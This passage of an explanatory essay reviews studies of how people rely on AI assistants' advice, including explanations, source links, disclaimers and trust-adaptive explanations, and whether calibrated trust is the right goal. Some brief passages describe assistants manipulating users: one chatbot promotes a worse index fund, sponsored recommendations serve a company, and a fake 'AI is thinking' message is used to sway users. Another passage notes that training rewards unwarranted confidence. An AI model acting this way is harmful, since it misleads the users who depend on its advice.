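Every participant saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result. The experiment also can't show how useful an actual assistant's scores would be, because those aren't assigned by hand and their value depends on how well the model can identify its own mistakes.

### Reasons and links

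Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers without being asked, and many also provide links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested reasons and links separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants ended up agreeing with 33 of the 34 answers that ChatGPT initially got right and 9 of the 13 it initially got wrong. When the researchers then encouraged them to ask follow-up questions, such as why the answer might be wrong, they changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases and became more confident in 19.

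In the main experiment, 308 US adults answered eight questions with the help of an invented assistant called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, and it came with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, without learning which answers were right.

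| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. The useful comparison is between the first row and the others.

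Sources clearly helped calibration, raising people's agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering their agreement with wrong answers by 10. Explanations raised both, by 11 points for right answers and almost 5 for wrong ones. Kim and colleagues reported no significant difference between these two rises, so on this evidence, explanations mainly made people more willing to agree.

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. Without an explanation or sources, participants wanted to follow up on 65% of wrong answers. With an explanation, that fell to 28%, the same share as for right answers. With sources, they still wanted to follow up more often on wrong answers (47%) than on right ones (34%).

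Which feature gives better results overall depends on how often the assistant is right. Theta was right half the time. If the rates in the table also held for an assistant that was right on 900 of 1,000 questions, users would get about 627 correct answers with neither feature, 692 with sources, 721 with explanations and 742 with both. Explanations would beat sources because users would have so many right answers to accept. But users would also accept 83 of the 100 wrong answers with explanations, compared with 68 with sources. If those answers concerned drug interactions, the extra correct answers might not make up for the extra wrong ones users accepted.

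Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, so reading the sources is unlikely to fully explain why they help. When the assistant's answer was wrong, participants who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway.

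Theta's links were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues found that they were all real and relevant, and that the linked pages tended to be accurate even when Theta was wrong, so a reader could catch the mistake by clicking. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. An assistant that linked to irrelevant or unreliable pages could therefore gain the same credibility without helping users find its errors.

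In 3 of the 12 wrong explanations that Kim and colleagues used, one statement contradicted another. For example, the answer to a question about Brazil's share of South America's population was "yes", but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share just under half. People agreed with these three answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so we can't tell from this experiment whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers. The contradictions also arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

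### Warnings and extra effort

A company can also warn users or make its assistant's advice harder to accept without thinking. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of doing this with 400 US participants. Each person answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers arranged for the advice on the logic questions to be right about half the time.

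One group saw the advice alone. A second saw it followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw it with highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw an implicit answer, which argued for an option without naming it or, for the jars, left out the last step of the calculation.

The acceptance rates below come from the equivalents of RAIR and RSR that Bo and colleagues report for the logic questions. The last column shows d′ calculated from those rates, where a higher value means people were better at telling right advice from wrong.

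| Version | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting cut acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by nearly as much, 14 points. The implicit answer did better, cutting acceptance of wrong advice by 19 points and of right advice by 8. Only the disclaimer reduced acceptance of one kind of advice without reducing acceptance of the other.

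Bo and colleagues judged the versions by dividing the acceptance rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), while the other two increases were not significant. The measure is somewhat generous because the ratio can rise when people simply accept less advice overall. If people in the plain-advice group had been no better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ = 0.26) but had accepted only 38% of wrong advice, they would have accepted about 48% of right advice, and their ratio would have been about 1.27.

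The evidence for the disclaimer is weaker than it first appears. The researchers made twelve comparisons of this ratio between plain advice and another version, including those from three analyses of the jar task. They found one significant result, while chance alone would produce 0.6 on average at the usual 5% threshold. They acknowledge that correcting for the number of tests could change which results are significant.

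It is also unclear why the disclaimer would work. The same text appeared under right and wrong advice, so people couldn't use it to tell them apart. It could help only by making people examine the advice more closely, yet they spent about as long on the advice as people who saw no disclaimer. They also saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes, much as Parasuraman and Riley described people ignoring alarms after false ones.

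The highlighting may have been a problem because it marked words to which the model gave a low probability. A word can have a low probability because several others would do equally well, even if the model's confidence in the conclusion is high. Participants who saw words in red and pink rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw it without highlighting, so the highlighting seems to have made them doubt the advice as a whole.

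None of the three versions significantly improved the ratio for the jars. With the implicit answer, the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and towards unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%. The two drops were similar, so the missing step mostly put people off the advice altogether. They also took nearly twice as long over it, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. On both tasks, final answers were about as accurate with the added features as without them.

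People's confidence was also a poor guide. Across all versions of the logic task, it rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one. The disclaimer group was a partial exception, because its members' confidence rose less after a mistaken switch to the AI's answer than after a correct one.

### An assistant that adapts to trust

A disclaimer is the same for every user, however much they trust the assistant. *Adjust for Trust* tested an assistant that responded to each user's current level of trust. Lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, 30 problems each. For every problem, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's advice and confidence score, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

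Doctors' trust ratings predicted whether they then accepted a diagnosis. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. Trust therefore seems to have worked like a general willingness to accept advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

The assistant adapted to the last rating. If the rating was 4 or lower, it added three or four sentences supporting its answer, and the user had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. If the rating was above 8, it added a counter-explanation with one or two reasons the answer might be wrong. For ratings in between, it showed only its answer and confidence score.

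To check that they were not just exchanging one mistake for another, the researchers added the rate of accepting wrong advice to the rate of rejecting right advice. This sum falls only if one mistake decreases by more than the other increases, which is the same test used in the example of Ruth's warning. The supporting explanations reduced the sum by 9% to 38%, depending on the task, when trust was low, and the counter-explanations reduced it by 19% to 36% when trust was high.

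The approach also worked with an actual language model. Sixty people answered science questions with help from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and half of them had the adaptive version. At moments of low or high trust, the rates of rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice added up to 83.5% with the ordinary version and 68.2% with the adaptive one, so the gap between people's acceptance of right and wrong advice grew from about 17 points to 32. Their final answers were right 58.4% of the time with the ordinary version and 67.8% with the adaptive one.

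The timing of explanations seems to have mattered as well as their content. When the assistant showed supporting explanations with every answer, they were less useful and made the doctors' final diagnoses less accurate. The researchers suspect that people who constantly see explanations encounter more misleading ones and stop believing any of them. This might help reconcile the result with Kim and colleagues' finding, since Theta showed explanations whether or not the person was already inclined to agree.

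Forcing users to pause for 10 seconds before their final decision reduced their acceptance of wrong advice when their trust was high, but showing a 10-second message that the AI was thinking did not help when their trust was low.

The figures above for the two kinds of explanation are harder to interpret because they cover only the moments when users reported low or high trust. An explanation on one question can change the trust a user reports afterwards, so the "low trust" moments in the adaptive group may have involved different people and problems from those in the other group. But when the researchers compared the groups across all levels of trust, the version that used both kinds of explanation had the highest accuracy and the lowest sum of the two mistake rates, for both lay people and doctors. The groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 lay people each.

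Participants in the experiment learned the outcome of every problem, which shaped the trust they reported, and they rated their trust in the AI. Everyday assistants lack both the feedback and the ratings. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction, such as using the AI's accuracy on the last five problems. The estimates correlated with reported trust at between 0.25 and 0.51. None scored above 0.5 on F1 at identifying moments of high or low trust. F1 combines the share of such moments that a method finds with the share of its detections that are correct, so a method that misses half of the moments and is wrong in half of its detections would score 0.5.

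The assistant also responds to the user's level of trust whether or not that trust is justified. Suppose Ruth rates her trust in the assistant at 3 out of 10 because it has been wrong about medicines all week. Her distrust fits its performance, but the low rating still triggers a paragraph in favour of its next answer. The researchers recognise this limitation and suggest that a later version could respond to the mismatch between trust and trustworthiness. They add that high trust may do little harm when the AI is much more accurate than the user. To respond to the mismatch, however, an assistant would need a good estimate of its own reliability on the question at hand, which a useful confidence score also requires.

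### Does adapting to trust steer the user?

An assistant that adapts in this way selects what to tell people based on what it infers about their state of mind. One user sees the case for an answer while another sees the case against it, and neither knows what the other was shown. This could count as steering even if it improves their decisions, because someone else has decided which way to push each of them.

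The researchers reply that their aim is to recognise when trust is getting in the way of a person's reasoning, not to force or manipulate anyone. They oppose any use of the method that misrepresents what the AI believes, and encourage developers to tell users that the assistant is modelling their trust. They also accept that selective explanations won't suit every setting.

Disclosure partly answers the objection, because if Ruth knows that the assistant argues against itself when she seems too trusting, she can take that into account or ask to turn it off. But one method in the experiment would not meet the researchers' own standard very well. It displayed a message that the AI was thinking, when no additional reasoning was taking place, to make distrustful users take the advice more seriously.

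Disclosure also doesn't settle who should get which information. A good reason to doubt the answer about ibuprofen matters to Ruth whether she rates her trust in the assistant at 9 or at 7, but she would see it only if she chose 9. A developer could avoid this by making both kinds of explanation available to everyone and using trust only to decide which appears first. The experiment didn't test that arrangement, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain.

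An assistant that can tell when a user has stopped questioning it could raise a doubt at that moment. A company with other aims could use the same estimate of trust to have the assistant recommend a hotel that pays the company a commission.

### What developers aim for and what they measure

OpenAI and Anthropic publish guidance on how they want their models to behave. This guidance can show what a company is trying to achieve, but not whether users rely on its assistant more appropriately as a result.

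Instructing an assistant to admit when it is unsure helps only if two conditions are met. The assistant must express more doubt about its wrong answers than about its right ones, and users must then reject more of the wrong answers without giving up as many right ones. A company could check the first condition by running the model on questions with known answers, but checking the second requires users. Bo and colleagues' highlighting was a reasonable idea that made little progress on the second condition.

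Zhou and colleagues urge companies to measure how people rely on a system before releasing it. Their own method would be a start, but it hides the answers, so a company that used it alone would learn only whether reliance had gone up or down.

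## Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Most research on trust in AI assumes that people should trust a system as much as its performance warrants. Critics object that many personal decisions have no right answer to calibrate against, that people would often do better to follow a good AI every time, and that the goal gives users work that developers should do.

### A fork in the trail

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol describe a hiker who reaches a fork in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. She consults an AI tool, which recommends the left path because it is shorter. The tool is right about that, so she follows its advice. But the left path has no trees to shelter her, and when the storm gets worse she slips on the wet ground and injures her head.

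By the usual measures, the hiker relied on the AI appropriately because she accepted correct advice. But the length of the path was only part of her problem. She could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called a more experienced hiker, and her exchange with the tool covered none of those options.

Benk and Sokol explain the case with a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, a person can list everything that might happen and what would follow from each choice. She may know the probabilities, as in a lottery, or be able to find them out. In a large-world problem, she can't make a complete list, and she may be unsure what her options are or what she wants. Benk and Sokol cite the statistician Leonard Savage, who thought it "ridiculous" to apply the standard theory of rational choice to such problems. That theory tells people to choose the option with the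 best expected result, which they can't calculate without a list of possible results.

Relationship advice is often a large-world problem. Suppose Omar's girlfriend has taken a job in another city, and he asks an assistant whether to move there with her. It says yes. Calibrated trust needs a known right answer, but nobody can tell whether this advice was right, because even in ten years Omar will know only how the choice he made turned out, not how the other would have.

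It also needs a stable standard. If the assistant spends an hour asking Omar about his sense of adventure, he may come to value adventure more and then judge the advice by a preference the conversation helped create. And it needs a fixed choice, but Omar could move for a six-month trial, or realise that he should first decide whether he wants to stay in the relationship. Without a right answer to count, RAIR and RSR can't measure how well he used the advice.

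Benk and Sokol add that trusting an AI is only one of several strategies for making a decision. They draw on a list by Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit that includes following a rule, keeping to a routine, taking small steps and delegating. Omar's six-month trial would be a small step, while following the assistant's advice would be delegating. With calibrated trust, he can judge whether the assistant deserves to be given the decision, but he may have no good reason to delegate it to anyone. Benk and Sokol would rather have AI systems help people work out their goals, options and a suitable strategy.

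### What makes a decision bad?

Decision theorists reply that researchers must define a decision before they can call it bad. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) lists what they have to specify: the possible states of the world, the information people receive about them, the available choices, and a rule for scoring each choice. Guo and colleagues' measure, which separates reliance loss from discrimination loss, requires the same specifications.

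The best choice also depends on what a person could have known. In one of Hullman and colleagues' examples, people see a weather forecast and decide whether to bring an umbrella. Someone who brings one may have chosen well even if it stays dry. Researchers should judge whether the umbrella was the best choice given the forecast and the scoring rule, which they should tell participants beforehand.

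Another of their examples shows what happens when researchers leave out part of the problem. In an imagined study, participants see election forecasts and choose whether to vote. Voting costs nothing, and they earn 25 cents whenever their candidate wins a simulated election. The simulation ignores their votes, but the instructions don't make this clear. The researchers then praise one way of displaying the forecast because people who see it respond more to how close the race is. They have no basis for this, since voting doesn't affect anyone's earnings, so neither choice is better than the other.

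Such gaps are common. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, and 39 of them drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information to work out the best choice in even one version of the experiment. The other 29 could still show that an AI changed people's accuracy, but not that participants had decided badly.

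Hullman and colleagues think researchers who reject this standard should defend another "with equivalent rigor". Researchers who want to explore what people value in a realistic situation should describe what they find, not grade it. They could also find out what people value in one study and use the answers as the scoring rule in a later one.

Benk and Sokol agree that many experiments specify their decisions poorly, but they think Guo and colleagues' method works only when someone has already specified the problem, which is often the hard part. In their view, restricting evaluation to well-specified problems excludes the decisions that matter most. A scoring rule based on what Omar said he valued before he talked to the assistant may no longer fit him afterwards, and researchers would have to decide whether to use his earlier or later values.

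Judging reliance by its outcome might seem easier. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues propose this for subjective, open-ended uses of language models. They would count reliance as appropriate if the user achieved the desired outcome, and as overreliance if the user didn't. The outcome could include the user's well-being, which researchers can measure with surveys of mood or stress.

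This would let researchers study Omar's question, but it conflicts with the umbrella example because it treats bad luck as bad judgment. The hiker would count as overreliant even if most people who took the left path got home safely. Outcomes are more informative for large groups, where luck tends to even out. If researchers gave a random half of 1,000 couples access to an assistant, and those couples were less happy than the rest a year later, that would be a good reason to worry about its advice, although nobody could say which couples it had misled.

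Benk and Sokol have no finished alternative either. They would judge a decision by how well the person framed it and whether the strategy suited it, and they admit that many people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success. They argue that researchers apply calibration to problems it doesn't fit, not that trust is irrelevant, and this limited claim is convincing. Calibration does suit Ruth's question about whether she can safely take ibuprofen every day with her blood pressure tablets. The question has an answer, and she is better off if her trust matches the assistant's ability to give it. Omar's decision also includes such questions, like what rent he would pay and how much notice his employer requires. But most of the experiments on appropriate reliance used trivia, logic puzzles, skin lesions and other tasks with known answers, so they provide little evidence about how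 well people use advice on whether to move for love.

### When always following the AI works better

Even when a question has a right answer, a user's judgment may do more harm than good. If an AI is much better than she is at answering such questions, she could accept everything it tells her. Accepting some answers and rejecting others is worthwhile only if it gives better results.

To compare the two policies, let A be the number of questions where only the AI is right, U the number where only the user is right, and B the number where both are right from the start. Assume that she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it, and that neither policy produces a right answer when both are wrong. The number of right answers is then

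Always following = B + A

Selective trust = B + RAIR × A + RSR × U

B appears in both lines, so it makes no difference. Selective trust wins if

RSR × U > (1 − RAIR) × A.

The left side is the number of right answers she saves by rejecting wrong advice, and the right side is the number she loses by rejecting right advice. On Ruth's 100-question test, only Ruth was right on 20 questions and only the assistant was right on 40. With an RSR of 0.40 and a RAIR of 0.75, she saves 8 answers and loses 10, so she would have done better by always following the assistant.

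Small changes can reverse the result:

| Only user right (U) | Only AI right (A) | RSR | RAIR | Saved | Lost | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 8 | 10 | Always follow |
| 20 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 12 | 10 | Selective trust |
| 30 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 12 | 7.5 | Selective trust |
| 5 | 55 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 2 | 13.75 | Always follow |
| 5 | 55 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.5 | 2.75 | Selective trust |

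Ruth's modest ability to tell right advice from wrong is enough if the assistant is no better than she is. But if the assistant is right in 55 of the 60 cases where they disagree, she has to be extremely good at spotting its mistakes and must almost never reject correct advice.

Dividing both sides of the condition by U and by (1 − RAIR) shows that selective trust does better than always following the AI if RSR / (1 − RAIR) is greater than A / U. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people rejected about 80% of the wrong advice that contradicted them and 66% of the right advice that did, a ratio of about 1.2. People who accept advice at those rates would do better to follow the AI every time once it is right in more than about 1.2 disagreements for each one in which they are right. Many assistants probably exceed that ratio on subjects their users know little about.

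Two experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed fit this pattern. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine with the help of an AI that was much better at it. Whichever explanation they saw, participants would have done better by always following the AI. Even someone who always knew when to overrule it would have done only slightly better than that, so Guo and colleagues consider the experiment poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment on law school admissions, the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People using the AI did better than either the AI or people alone, but they still missed many chances to improve.

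Schemmer and colleagues require the human-AI pair to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, and *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* treats this requirement as part of the definition of appropriate reliance. By that standard, a person who should have followed the AI every time cannot have relied on it appropriately, even if her RAIR and RSR each look good.

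### What average accuracy leaves out

The condition treats every mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the left side has to be multiplied by k. For Ruth's original test, 8 × k exceeds 10 once k is more than 1.25, so selective trust is better if accepting a wrong answer does over 25% more harm than rejecting a right one. For selective trust to be better with the assistant that is right in 55 of 60 disagreements, k would have to be about 7, which is easy to imagine for questions about doses but not for questions about film stars.

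The best policy may therefore be a mixture of accepting and checking. Ruth could accept whatever the assistant tells her about recipes and the history of aspirin, and check everything it tells her about combining medicines. She would only need to know which subjects are dangerous, not which individual answers are wrong. She could check with a pharmacist, who would catch far more of the assistant's mistakes than she would with her RSR of 0.40.

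Average accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes an assistant makes. Suppose one assistant gets 10 of 1,000 medical questions wrong, including one where it recommends twice the safe dose. Another gets 30 wrong, all about when a drug came onto the market. The first is more accurate, 99% against 97%, but is worse to follow without thinking.

Accuracy measured on single attempts can hide inconsistency too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four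 times each, for 16 right answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 85.8%.

Small differences in the usual score became large ones on the stricter measure, which requires all 16 attempts in a group to be right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter measure, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 95.6% to 80.5%. Some decline is inevitable, since 16 attempts offer more chances to fail than one. But if Astra's mistakes had been spread at random, it would have got only about 70% of the groups entirely right (0.978^16). It did much better because it made most of its mistakes on the same few questions, which it got wrong nearly every time.

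A user can catch some of an inconsistent model's mistakes by asking again and noticing that the answer has changed, but this doesn't work when a model repeats the same mistake. She also can't rely much on having tested a similar question. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three variants together accounted for 11. Someone who had tried the assistant on one of those three would have had good reason to trust it, and would probably have been misled by its answer to the fourth.

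These figures don't show how often assistants fail in daily use. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, more than half of the questions involve images, and errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Inconsistency alone also doesn't refute the case for always following an assistant's answers, because the best models still scored higher than people. People working without tools got 90.8% right on the one question they tried from each group, even though the researchers had kept only groups where at least three of four people solved that question.

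More encouragingly for selective trust, people and models had different weaknesses. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' weakest tasks, but people found them comparatively easy. The researchers compared accuracy on different sets of questions, so this doesn't establish where people would beat the best models. But when two sources make different mistakes, a person can gain by dividing the work between them by type of task, without having to spot individual errors.

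Advice can also be accurate but serve someone other than the user. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that justified trust depends on alignment as well as competence. A researcher who checked only the facts would count the holiday assistant's sponsored recommendations as right answers, and the condition above would then favour following them every time. To prevent this, the researcher would have to define the right answer as the one best for the user, which is much harder to check.

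Someone known to follow every recommendation is also a tempting target for manipulation. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot that promoted the worse index fund persuaded only some people, but it would have persuaded everyone if they had always followed its recommendations. Users who always follow recommendations also do nothing to limit harm, since every wrong answer leads to a wrong decision.

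Ibrahim and colleagues reject the idea that more capable AI will make overreliance a minor problem. They expect the remaining errors to be harder to detect, and they think people should continue to oversee AI for legal and social reasons. They also warn that people who let AI think for them may lose the skills they need to judge it. The first point partly supports the opposing view. If errors become rarer and harder to spot, both U and RSR fall, and following every answer looks increasingly good. Lost skills have the same effect, because a doctor who no longer practises diagnosis will be right in fewer of her disagreements with the AI each year. Judging by her records, it would seem that she should always defer to the AI, even though deferring had caused part of the gap between her performance and the AI's.

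### Who should do the work?

Asking users to calibrate their trust can also give developers an excuse. If Ruth takes ibuprofen every day because an AI assistant told her to, the assistant's developer can point to the notice under the chat window about verifying important information. Kara, writing for an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, criticises a related shift in how people discuss trustworthy AI. Developers ask how to make people want to trust a system instead of whether it deserves trust, which makes trust a matter of product design rather than ethics or governance.

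Developers have some clear advantages over users in preventing harm. Halving the number of wrong answers would prevent as many bad decisions as halving the share of people who accept them, but a developer can correct a model once for everybody, without causing anyone to reject right answers. Users would each have to learn which answers to doubt, and those who know least about medicine would find this hardest, although they probably need the most protection.

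Ibrahim and colleagues want measuring and reducing overreliance to become a central part of developing language models. Many of their proposals concern the model itself. People who rate answers during training often prefer confident-sounding ones, whether or not they are correct, so training can teach a model to sound confident. Developers could change how they reward answers to penalize unwarranted certainty. They could also redesign the product around the model, for example by adding an extra click before an important decision or removing typing indicators that make software seem human.

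Ibrahim and colleagues also support teaching users how AI systems work and where they fail. They ask for plainer information about performance, since a score of 85% on a technical benchmark means little to most people. But they doubt that education can achieve much while products encourage overreliance. They see a similar limit to regulation, which needs reliable measurements of when overreliance occurs.

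Sceptics say there is little evidence of widespread overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues answer that researchers lack good ways to measure it outside controlled experiments, and that waiting for proof would be unwise because some harms, such as lost skills, develop slowly. This is a good argument for measuring overreliance, but it can't show that overreliance is common, because missing evidence is consistent with either a small or a large problem. It is also unclear how much the proposed remedies would help. In the experiments on warnings and highlighting, some features that seemed sensible only made people more cautious about all advice.

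There is still a strong case for informed users, because they know things that developers don't. The maker of Ruth's assistant can't know that she takes blood pressure tablets unless she mentions them, or whether a wrong answer about a cake recipe would spoil a quiet evening or a wedding. Informed users also provide some protection against developers whose interests differ from theirs, because companies have less reason to spend money on reliability if people can't tell a reliable assistant from a merely pleasant one.

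Under the rule that Hullman and colleagues apply to experiments, researchers can't say that participants chose badly unless the participants were given enough information to choose well. The same rule is a reasonable way to divide responsibility between a company and its users. A company can't fairly blame a user for accepting a wrong answer if nothing she could see or easily find out distinguished it from a right one. A general warning that the assistant can make mistakes doesn't help her tell them apart, because it applies equally to every answer.

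Some of the necessary information must come from outside the conversation. Manzini and colleagues call for evidence about how developers design assistants, how their organisations operate, and how third parties oversee them. In Ruth's case, the company might test its assistant on common drug interactions, let an independent body check the results, and have the assistant ask what else she is taking before it answers. She would then be responsible for telling it about her tablets, and for calling the pharmacist if it said it wasn't sure.
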